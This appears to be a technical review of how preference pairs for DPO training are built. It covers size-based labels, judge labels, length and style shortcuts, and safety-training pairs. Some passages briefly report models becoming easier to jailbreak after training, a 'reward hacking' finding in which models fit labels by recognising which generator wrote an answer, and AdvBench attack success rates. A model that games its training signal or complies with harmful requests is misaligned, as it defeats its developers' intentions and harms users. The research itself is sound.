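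Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs and printed three, which reward different things. In the first, a teacher's class shares 30 cupcakes. Qwen 3B correctly finds that four are left, while Qwen 1.5B forgets the two adults in the room and answers six. In the second, a user asks when humans first settled. Qwen 3B gives a list with bold labels for each continent but places an early European settlement in the Levant, while Qwen 1.5B gives one muddled paragraph. In the third, both models correctly answer "Yes" to a question that needs nothing more, and Qwen 3B adds an explanation. Only the first pair clearly rewards a correct answer. The second rewards detail and formatting along with a mistake in geography, and the third rewards showing one's reasoning, which may partly explain why the maths scores improved.

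Training on the Qwen 3B pairs also made the model easier to jailbreak, and the share of attempts it resisted fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues suspect that the pairs taught this directly, because Qwen 3B itself resists fewer attempts than Qwen 1.5B (57.6% against 71.1%). That can't fully explain the drop, because resistance also fell by eight points after training on the Llama 3B and 1B pairs, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs lowered resistance by eleven points.

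The delta learning experiments tested how large the quality gap has to be, using 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, with GPT-4o rating the answers out of five. Benchmark scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 and then levelled off, and the original Tülu 3 pairs fell on the same curve. (Two of the pairings lowered scores; the next section covers such failures.) Once the chosen answers were about as good as the starting model's own, making them better added little. This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Both findings could hold if the pairs in that study already had gaps beyond the point where the curve flattens, since lowering the quality of the rejected answers would then change very little.

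### The same answers with GPT-4o's labels

As a baseline, Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs of Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, and it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time. DPO gave an average score of 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size rule. The differences were larger on some individual benchmarks. GPT-4o's labels gave a higher score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) and a lower score on MATH (40.6 against 42.6).

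The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the other model's on AlpacaEval's prompts. Both models learned from the same text, so the extra length must come from the labels, and GPT-4o's labels were the ones that favored longer answers.

The size rule had an advantage in this dataset, because "longer is better" was a less reliable rule than in many refinement datasets. The chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. With the smallest Qwen models, the averages were 777 and 1,318. Geng and colleagues think the smaller models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. A few such answers can raise the rejected average even if the chosen answer is longer in most pairs, so the averages do not rule out a length bias.

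Both this study and Olmo 3 also trained with a version of DPO that divides each response's log ratio by its length in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

SimPO corrects for length in the same way. The values of $\beta$ are much larger than the usual 0.1, but for a 500-token response, a $\beta$ of 5 works like an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.01. Results on length from these experiments may not hold for standard DPO.

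### Reversed labels and bold headers

DPO might improve a model for reasons unrelated to which answer is marked as chosen. To test this, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts. They trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers in one run and the 3B model's answers in another. In the first run, the chosen answers were therefore no better than what the 8B model could already produce.

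The experiment with bold section headers has the same structure, but the two answers differ by design only in how many headers they contain. The same 3B Llama model wrote both, and a program checked the count. Side by side, the two experiments look like this:

| Training | Quality: average of eight benchmarks | Style: bold headers per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 5.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 62.7 | 4.4 |
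| DPO, intended order (larger over smaller; three headers over two) | 64.3 | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed order | 63.2 | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headers on both sides | | 6.1 |

In both columns, training the model to imitate the chosen answers lowers the score, training it to prefer them to worse answers raises it, and reversing the labels lowers it below where it started. The reversed-label control rules out the possibility that any DPO training would have raised the score, but it can't show that the model learned quality. If the 8B model's answers had differed from the 3B model's only in some habit that the benchmarks happen to reward, reversing the labels would have produced the same drop.

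Training on the quality gap raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Scores improved on seven of the eight benchmarks, but half of the gain came from IFEval. Training on pairs that differed by one header multiplied the number of headers by almost 14, and in one printed example the answer went from five headers to 89. The preferred answer had the extra header in every pair, while the larger Llama's answer was only sometimes the better one.

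The header experiment probably produced a stronger effect than an accidental artifact would, for two reasons. First, the prompts asked for bold sections, both in training and in the printed test example, so the model may have learned to overdo something it had been told to do. Second, Geng and colleagues chose the learning rate and $\beta$ on a validation set, presumably to get more headers. A developer who tuned the same settings for benchmark scores would probably notice an answer made entirely of headers and stop earlier. A milder effect, such as a few more headers than a reader wants, would be easy to miss.

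In the Tülu experiment, the AlpacaEval score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, twice the score of the model that wrote the chosen answers. The hypothesis predicts that training can push quality beyond that of the chosen responses, but training also pushed the use of headers beyond them. AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for layout or tone, so its score cannot separate gains in quality from changes in style. The gains on GSM8K and IFEval are harder to attribute to style, since GSM8K has fixed answers and a program checks IFEval responses.

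### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning works in logistic regression, a setting simple enough to analyse completely. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers that must be sorted into one of two classes. A model is a direction in the same $d$-dimensional space, and it puts $x$ in class 1 if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The direction $\theta^*$ classifies every input correctly. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$, and falls steadily from 100% at 0 degrees to 50% at 90 degrees.

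A student learns from two teachers. For every input, the better teacher's label is the chosen response and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one. Where the teachers agree, the two cancel and the student learns nothing. Where they disagree, the student moves toward the better teacher's label, even when that label is wrong. Averaged over many inputs, the student moves along the difference between the two teachers' directions. This helps, at least to begin with, if

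$$\kappa = \underbrace{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)}_{\text{signal}}-\underbrace{\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle}_{\text{noise}} > 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The vectors $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are their errors, the part of each model's direction perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The angle brackets measure how closely two vectors line up.

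The signal depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is, and it shrinks as the student improves. The noise is harmful when the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the errors the student already makes. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so for most pairs of teachers the noise is close to zero.

Geng and colleagues give the example of an 80% accurate student with teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. They prove that at least 90% of such teacher pairs help the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a signal of 0.096, while the noise at 2,000 dimensions is typically about 0.013 in either direction, so the 90% guarantee is conservative.

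The same geometry shows how small the benefit can be. If all the errors are unrelated, stopping at the best possible point raises the student's accuracy from 80.0% to only about 80.2%. If training never stops, the student ends up pointing along the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy falls to 57%, lower than either teacher's. The theorem explains why the direction can be right, but not gains as large as those on Tülu. It does fit a finding in *Olmo 3*, where performance on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

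Real generators make systematic errors. Two models from one family probably share many faults, and shared faults cancel in $e_c-e_r$, so it makes sense to pair models from the same family. The differences that come with size remain, including any tendency of larger models to write longer or more structured answers. If the student already writes too much, that difference aligns with its own error, and the noise term grows. Artifacts recur by definition, so the theorem's assumption that they are noise that usually averages out fails in the cases that matter for constructed pairs.

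### Olmo 3 and answers that no longer help as examples

The developers of Olmo 3, also at the Allen Institute for AI, applied the recipe to a model that reasons at length before answering. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both in their thinking mode. Unlike in the Tülu experiment, the chosen answers came from a model much stronger than the one in training:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
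|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen answers) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected answers) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| The same, with more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| The same, with DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

(AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.)

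More SFT lowered all ten scores, although the model was trained on better answers than it could write itself. The developers conjecture that these answers were worse than the ones it had already studied. Repeating SFT may itself cause some of the loss, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 1.2 points in Geng and colleagues' test just by training on its own answers. Pairing the same answers with rejected ones produced a gain of 2.6 points.

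The gain is largest in maths and code, where answers are right or wrong. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when each had up to 32 attempts, so it did not just become more consistent on problems it could already solve. After a further stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the version with DPO still averaged higher than the version without it (74.1 against 71.9), although each figure comes from a single run. Longer reasoning may account for some of these gains, because the developers observe that extra length helps on reasoning tasks.

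IFEval is the exception. Qwen3 32B beats Qwen3 0.6B on it by 25 points, so the chosen answers should have followed instructions far better. Yet DPO lowered Olmo's score by 4.5 points. A large gap in ability between two generators does not guarantee that a model trained on their answers will learn that ability. The prompts may not have required instruction following often enough, or some other difference between the answers may have been easier to learn.

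### Correct answers or better reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which differences between chosen and rejected answers a reasoning model learns. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of answers to maths problems. In one set, the chosen answer came from s1-7B and the rejected one from s1-3B, and neither was checked for correctness. In another, both came from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, and the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. The two sets helped about equally.

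In the next experiment, Nemotron-4B wrote every answer, so the preferred and rejected answers came from the same model. Four datasets built from the same 3,500 problems covered each combination of correct and incorrect answers. The starting model scored about 71.1% on maths. Training it to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones gave the highest score, 73.0%, and training it on pairs of incorrect answers gave the lowest, 71.9%. Pairs of correct answers gave a score in between, as did pairs where the incorrect answer was preferred to the correct one.

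Lee and colleagues' results do not really support their conclusion that much of what the model learns lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. Swapping the labels reverses the direction in which DPO first pushes the model, for reasoning as much as for correctness. Solutions that end in a wrong answer presumably contain worse reasoning on average, so preferring them should have done harm, as reversed labels did in Geng and colleagues' control. If both directions help, some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with the labels. The choice of checkpoint may explain part of this, since Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing one from shortly before training converged, which would tend to lift all four scores above the starting point. A run with random labels would show how much of the gain depends on the labels.

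On science and engineering questions, models trained on the two datasets with incorrect rejected answers scored 57.3% and 57.1%, while those trained on the two with correct rejected answers scored 56.7% and 56.6%. This suggests that the rejected answers matter slightly more than the preferred ones, but the differences are very small.

For their other experiments, Lee and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rate the reasoning on five scales from one to five. Factuality means using the numbers and conditions in the problem. Strategy coherence means having a sensible plan, and step coherence means that each step follows from the last. Computational precision covers arithmetic, and signal-to-noise covers padding and repetition. With s1-3B always writing the rejected answers, the average gap on every scale grew with the model that wrote the chosen ones:

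| Chosen answers from | Step coherence | Strategy coherence | Factuality | Computational precision | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.81 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.34 |

As these gaps widened, the trained model's maths scores barely changed, but it improved at science questions and programming, which were not in the training data. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the better reasoning in the chosen answers. That is plausible, but every other difference between the small and large models was growing too. One model produced all the ratings, and no person checked whether "step coherence" measures valid steps or just confident, orderly writing.

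They also trained on only the pairs with the widest gaps. The top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as all 16,500, and step coherence was the most reliable scale for choosing them. But it is hard to attribute the result to step coherence in particular, because 87% of the top 1,000 pairs by that scale were also in the top 1,000 by strategy coherence. There was also no comparison with 5,000 random pairs, so the result could mean either that the selection works or that the full dataset was larger than necessary.

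### Length control in Olmo 3

For Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without a long chain of reasoning, the developers used both kinds of label. They made constructed pairs with the same two Qwen3 models and judged pairs with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These are the results for a 7B model under development:

| Training pairs | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | BigBenchHard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
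| None | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| Judged, first version | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 |
| Judged, with weaker rejected answers | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Larger model over smaller | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
| Both kinds together | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 |

The first judged version did no better than the pairs made for the previous Olmo model, probably because nearly all the answers came from strong models and were too similar in quality. The developers fixed this by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one. This raised the average by two points but also made the judged pairs more like constructed ones, since a weak model's answer now presumably loses most of the time.

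Constructed and judged pairs did equally well on average but had different strengths. The size rule was much better for maths but again lowered the IFEval score, which the judged pairs kept nearly unchanged. Combining the two gave the best result, although about 70% of the improvement over the size rule alone came from BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning puzzles.

Having a judge compare the answers did not protect the data from length bias, since both kinds of pairs favored long answers to almost the same degree. The chosen answer was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and more than 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs built with the size rule.

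To counter it, the developers filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote much shorter answers, which testers on the team almost always preferred, but it scored lower on benchmarks where longer answers do better, especially MATH and AIME. The filter applied only to conversational pairs, so the model had evidently been carrying a habit of writing long answers from chat over to maths. The habit was an artifact of the chat data, but it helped in maths because writing more gives the model room to work through a problem.

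Starting reinforcement learning from the length-controlled model gave a better final model than starting from one that had scored higher after DPO but wrote longer answers. Most scores also improved more steadily during training. The developers' explanation for the 7B model is that reinforcement learning cut off responses at 8,000 tokens, so a model that used fewer tokens for each step could get more done within the limit.

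## When training learns which model wrote the answer

The size rule doesn't always work as well as it did for Tülu and Olmo 3. Curci and colleagues tested it on seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. All seven did better with judged pairs of answers from many generators than with pairs in which Qwen3-4B's answer was always labeled better than Qwen3-0.6B's. The researchers' explanation is that when the same two models write every pair, any habit that distinguishes them also predicts the label. The model being trained can then fit the labels by learning which generator wrote each answer.

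### How well one habit predicts the label

Take any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen answers that have it and $p_r$ the share of rejected answers that have it. A scorer that looks only at bullets picks the answer that has them, and guesses if both answers do or neither does. If only the chosen answer has bullets in a share $a$ of pairs, and only the rejected answer has them in a share $b$, the scorer's accuracy is

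$$a+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

Pairs in which both answers have bullets add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $a-b$ is the same as $p_c-p_r$. If bullets are more common in the rejected answers, the scorer can pick the answer without them. The general formula is therefore

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen answer always comes from the larger model, which uses bullets in 90% of its answers, while the smaller model uses them in 30%. If the models write independently, only the chosen answer has bullets in 63% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has them in 3%. A scorer that prefers bullets and guesses on the other 34% will pick the chosen answer 80% of the time.

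Curci and colleagues assume in their proof that the two answers are written independently, but the formula holds without that assumption, so it also applies to refined, edited and fused answers, where one answer depends on the other.

More data from the same two models doesn't help. The 90% and 30% rates come from the models themselves, so bullets predict the label 80% of the time whether the dataset has a thousand pairs or a million. Random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but a consistent difference between the models biases training in the same direction in every batch.

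Real models also differ in more than one habit. If a larger model has each of 20 unrelated habits in 60% of its answers and a smaller model has each in 40%, any one habit predicts the label 60% of the time, but the count of all 20 predicts it 90% of the time. A dataset can therefore reveal which model wrote each answer even if every feature someone checks predicts the label only weakly on its own.

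Averages over a whole dataset can hide habits too. If the larger model boxes its final answers more often than the smaller one in maths but less often in physics, the two differences may cancel, so boxes seem not to predict which model wrote the answer. But a language model can distinguish maths from physics and learn a separate shortcut for each.

Using more generators helps when $p_c-p_r$ is positive for some pairs of generators and negative for others, because the formula for a mixed dataset uses the average over pairs. If three equally common pairs have differences of 0.6, −0.3 and 0, the average is 0.1 and bullets predict the label correctly only 55% of the time. But if stronger models generally write longer answers, the differences in length all have the same sign and mixing will not remove them. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this case and leave it for later work.

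### Judged pairs against five fixed pairs

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the prompts but replaced the judged answers with answers from two models of the same family, and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. They trained with the length-normalised version of DPO that Olmo 3 also used.

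OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.80 points on average over four benchmarks with the original judged data. With the fixed pairs, it lost 0.14 points on average. The table also shows the average gain for four other models (Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B, Qwen1.5-4B and Mistral-7B) over seven benchmarks:

| Training pairs | Chosen answer is longer | Gain, OLMo2-1B-SFT | Average gain, four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
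| Judged, many generators | 55% | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma2 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo2 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo2 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.4 | +1.0 |

Length bias does not explain the poor results, although it is severe in the Qwen3 and Gemma2 pairs. The Qwen3-4B answer is longer in 81.66% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. The OLMo2 pairs have almost no length bias, yet they were among the worst for OLMo2-1B-SFT, while being the best or close to it for the four other models.

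The judged data did not always give the larger gain. For Mistral-7B, the gain was 0.80 points with the Gemma2 pairs and 0.52 with the judged data.

### Testing the explanation

Curci and colleagues support their explanation with two kinds of evidence. First, they tracked how often the implicit reward ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one during training. This reward accuracy was about 27% higher with fixed pairs than with judged data, while benchmark scores barely improved. They call this reward hacking. They reason that the extra accuracy must come from something other than the prompts or the quality differences, since those were the same in both datasets.

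Only the prompts were the same, though; the answers were new, and so were their quality differences. A rule-based label is also legitimately easier to fit than a judge's choices. A judge often has to pick between two nearly equal answers and sometimes picks the worse one, which limits how accurately any model can predict its choices. If one generator is better most of the time, a model that judges quality well will agree with the size rule more often than with a noisy judge.

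Curci and colleagues do not report how often the larger model's answer is actually better, which we would need to know to rule this out.

The second kind of evidence is a classifier that sees only style. They described answers to GSM8K's maths problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, and left out length. On one OLMo2 pair, the classifier reached an AUROC of 83%, and on another pair, which they picked as an extreme case, it reached 100%. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so 50% is guessing.)

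This shows that the shortcut exists, at least in maths, but not that DPO learned it or that learning it lowered the scores. Curci and colleagues did not change any style feature and retrain, which they consider impractical on such varied data. They also give no matching figure for the judged data, so we can't tell how much easier the fixed pairs are to separate.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 probably made the habits stand out more, because a low temperature makes a model's most likely choices even more likely. Suppose that at the normal temperature of 1 the larger model boxes its answer 80% of the time and the smaller one 40%, and that the choice depends on a single token. At 0.2, the rates become 99.9% and 12%, and whether the answer is boxed correctly predicts the label 94% of the time instead of 70%.

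The judged data also differ from the fixed pairs in several ways. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 developers built their preference data from answers by more than a dozen outside models, from GPT-4o down to MPT-7B, and by their own SFT models. Replacing the judged data with a fixed pair removes the judge, the variety, some very strong answers and the model's own answers together. Any of these changes could account for part of the 4.80 points.

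### More generators or weaker rejected answers

To isolate variety, Curci and colleagues built two more datasets without a judge. One mixed seven of the models from the fixed pairs. The other used nine models, mostly different ones, sorted into three tiers by their benchmark scores. Each pair combined two tiers, and the model from the higher tier always wrote the chosen answer. These are the average gains in points:

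| Training pairs | Qwen2-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair, average of five | +0.55 | +0.82 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| One fixed pair, best of five | +1.32 | +1.64 | +0.98 | +0.80 |
| Seven of the same models, mixed | +0.79 | +1.21 | +0.11 | +0.49 |
| Nine models in three tiers | +1.45 | +2.00 | +0.54 | +0.06 |
| Judged, many generators | +3.18 | +3.83 | +2.64 | +0.52 |

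The nine-model dataset beat the average fixed pair for three of the four models, which Curci and colleagues take as support for their explanation, but it beat the best fixed pair for only two. The gains came mainly from IFEval, which tests instruction following. On the other six benchmarks combined, two models did better with the nine-model dataset than with the average fixed pair, and two did worse.

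Mixing the original models is the cleaner test of variety, and it helped less, scoring at most 0.4 points above the average fixed pair. Switching to the nine models also changed the quality of the rejected answers. The lowest tier scores 31% to 41% on GSM8K, below all four models being trained (45% to 55%). OLMo2-1B-Instruct and Gemma2-9B, which score 67% and 80%, wrote rejected answers in the fixed pairs. Part of the improvement may therefore come from no longer training models to avoid answers better than their own. The tiers also differ widely on IFEval, which could explain why that score rose most.

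With nine models, the generator still determines the label. A scorer that recognised all nine and ranked them by tier would be right on every pair. This shortcut is harder to learn because the scorer has to recognise nine styles instead of two, and because the middle tier's answers are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others.

A judge can break the link between which model wrote an answer and whether it is preferred, while still leaving a clear gap in quality. For the judged pairs in *Olmo 3*, the developers took exactly two of the four answers to each prompt from a list of seven weak models. Without this requirement, only about a third of prompts would have had at least two weak answers. The rejected answers come from several models, and the judge can still pick a weak model's answer as the best.

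### Why the size rule worked elsewhere

The closest earlier comparison is Geng and colleagues' test on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where the size rule matched the judged data. Both Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues took prompts from the OLMo 2 project, so the prompts are unlikely to explain the different outcomes. The sampling temperature can't explain them either, since Geng and colleagues used each model's most likely answer, which exaggerates habits even more. The size of the trained model isn't enough to explain them, because Curci and colleagues included models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

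Geng and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o's labels is weak evidence of how much harm the shortcut did, because both sets of labels contained it. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule about 80% of the time. If bullets predicted the size rule's label 80% of the time, they would still predict GPT-4o's label 68% of the time, even if GPT-4o ignored them.

A more promising explanation is how good the rejected answers were compared with those of the model in training. In the main Tülu experiment and for Olmo 3, a much weaker model than the one in training wrote the rejected answers. In the two pairings that lowered Tülu's scores, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected answers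 were much better than its own.

OLMo2-1B-SFT had a similar problem. In two of the fixed pairs, the rejected answers came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a further-trained version of the same model. OLMo2-1B-Instruct scores 67% on GSM8K, compared with 52% for OLMo2-1B-SFT. Training on either pair pushed OLMo2-1B-SFT away from this better version and lowered its average score.

This explanation is incomplete. Some pairs with strong rejected answers, such as Qwen 2.5 32B over 14B, did help Tülu. The OLMo2 pairs also helped the four other models slightly, even though OLMo2-1B-Instruct beats them on GSM8K.

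Training settings may also matter. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often caused large losses with fixed pairs, so they extended their search down to $10^{-8}$. At the lower rates, some models may have changed very little. Mistral-7B, trained to prefer Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's, scored exactly the same as before on four of seven benchmarks. The sensitivity to learning rate is consistent with DPO quickly exaggerating a shortcut, but good rejected answers could also cause it.

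### When two models from one family learn different things

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, report many successes with fixed pairs and two failures. They used the size rule to train Qwen3-8B separately on seven pairs of generators, three for maths problems and four for search tasks, in which a model looks up information over several steps. Every pair raised the average score, by 0.8 to 4.7 points on reasoning and 0.2 to 3.0 on search. Both generators in every pair were weaker than Qwen3-8B.

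The failures involved models trained to search without a real search engine. ZeroSearch trains its models with another language model that imitates one. When ZeroSearch's 7B model wrote the chosen answers and its 3B model the rejected ones, Qwen3-8B lost 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. Pairs from a second method, SSRL, failed similarly. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models were trained with different imitators and so learned different habits. If so, the contrast between their answers reflects habits unrelated to skill as well as differences in skill.

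However, a drop of 1.3 points is weak evidence. When Sun and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, the MuSiQue scores of their combined models varied by at least 3 points. They also did not test their explanation for ZeroSearch.

Their analysis of search behaviour gives clearer evidence that a model picks up habits specific to a pair. Using a language model to label 500 runs, they measured how often Qwen3-8B checked information and how often it adapted its searches:

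| Training pairs | Checks information | Adapts its searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 75.9% | 14.7% |
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | 5.3% | 88.9% |

Training on the Search-R1 pair gave the largest gain of the four search pairs, but it also nearly eliminated checking, a much larger change than you would expect from a three-point gain. Training can therefore exaggerate one habit, suppress another and still improve the score.

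Sun and colleagues also checked the size rule against reference answers. When exactly one answer in a maths pair was correct, the larger model had written it only about two-thirds of the time, compared with 85% to 89% for search. Yet the maths pairs gave some of the largest gains, so label accuracy alone does not predict how useful a pair is.

Mixing data from several pairs did not beat the best single pair. Joint training on all four search pairs scored 52.8, compared with 53.7 for Search-R1 alone, and the result for reasoning was similar. Both joint scores were close to the average for the separate pairs. Training a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) on each pair and then merging the adapters did much better, scoring 58.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary skills. Merging may also dilute each pair's habits, as the merged model made from the two pairs in the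 table checked information in 61.2% of runs and adapted its searches in 56.7%.

### When avoiding one generator helps

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, kept the chosen answers fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones. They first trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to coding problems. In every version of the DPO data, the chosen answer was another GPT-4o solution that passed its tests, and the rejected answer was a solution that failed at least one. Every version used the same 24,248 prompts, except where filtering removed some.

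For the 14B model, these are the shares of sampled solutions that passed the tests on new problems:

| Source of the rejected answers | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|
| None (more SFT on the chosen answers) | 60.9% |
| The 14B model after SFT | 58.2% |
| The 14B model before SFT | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, answers moved to other prompts | 62.0% |
| The same, with the code tokens shuffled | 61.7% |
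| Gibberish of matching length | 60.9% |

In every DPO version, knowing which answer GPT-4o wrote was enough to predict the label perfectly. Training on the smaller models' mistakes still worked better than more SFT, so a perfect link between generator and label does not prevent useful learning. Correctness also predicted the label perfectly, which helps, but this is rarely true when model size determines the label.

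The result for the model's own mistakes is harder to reconcile with a simple warning against stylistic differences. After SFT on GPT-4o's solutions, the 14B model presumably writes more like GPT-4o than a small untrained model does. Its mistakes should therefore leave fewer style clues, which is also the aim of CLAIR's minimal revisions, but they worked worst as rejected answers. Cai and colleagues suggest that near misses offer too little contrast when the model already assigns them high probability. They also sampled eight wrong answers from each source and compared those to which the model assigned higher and lower probability, matching length and test results. The lower-probability answers worked better for all five sources.

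Rejected answers that were moved to other prompts solved the wrong problem, but training with them still kept about 60% of the gain over gibberish. Even shuffled code did better than gibberish at all four model sizes, although only by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Some of the benefit therefore came from learning to avoid the kind of code the smaller model writes, whatever the prompt. This is useful when the tests run the code and ignore its style, but with chat answers it could teach a model to avoid a generator's harmless phrases.

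The gibberish result is also relevant to the high reward accuracy that Curci and colleagues observed, because it shows that labels that are easy to fit do not necessarily damage a model. The models learned to reject gibberish more strongly than real code, but this neither helped nor hurt the 14B model compared with more SFT. Damage presumably occurs when the clue that makes the labels easy to fit is something the model can overdo in its own answers, such as headings or length.

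Mixing sources again gave no extra benefit. As Cai and colleagues replaced more of the 14B model's own mistakes with Llama-3.2-1B's, the pass rate rose steadily from 59.7% to 63.3%, and no mixture beat Llama's mistakes alone. GPT-4o wrote all the chosen answers, so this tests mixing only among the rejected answers. The result fits the feature formula, in which a mixture's bias is the average of its sources' biases, so adding a worse source can make the data worse.

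## Stronger models' answers over the model's own in safety training

Cai and colleagues' coding models improved even though GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer. Similar preference pairs have worked much less well in safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of building the pairs in *More is Less*. Models trained to prefer another source's answers over their own complied with far more harmful requests than models trained only on their own answers.

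### Seven kinds of pairs

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions each of Mistral and Qwen with about 7 billion parameters. All six first went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. For the preference pairs, they took 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people compared models' answers. They used the same prompts for every recipe and trained with standard DPO.

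In three of the seven recipes, the rejected answer is always the model's own. The chosen answer comes from GPT-4o, from larger open models, or from SafeRLHF, where it is the one people preferred among answers written by models of the Alpaca family. In three other recipes, a reward model picks the best and worst of several answers, which come from the model itself, from all six models in training, or from a pool of 11 that adds GPT-4o and four larger models. The seventh recipe uses SafeRLHF's human-labelled pairs unchanged.

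The attack success rate is the share of 100 harmful requests, from a test set called AdvBench, for which GPT-4o gave the model's answer the worst of five harmfulness scores. These are the rates in percent, where lower is safer:

| Training pairs | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |
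| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger model's answer over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| Best over worst from six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Best over worst from 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| SafeRLHF's human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
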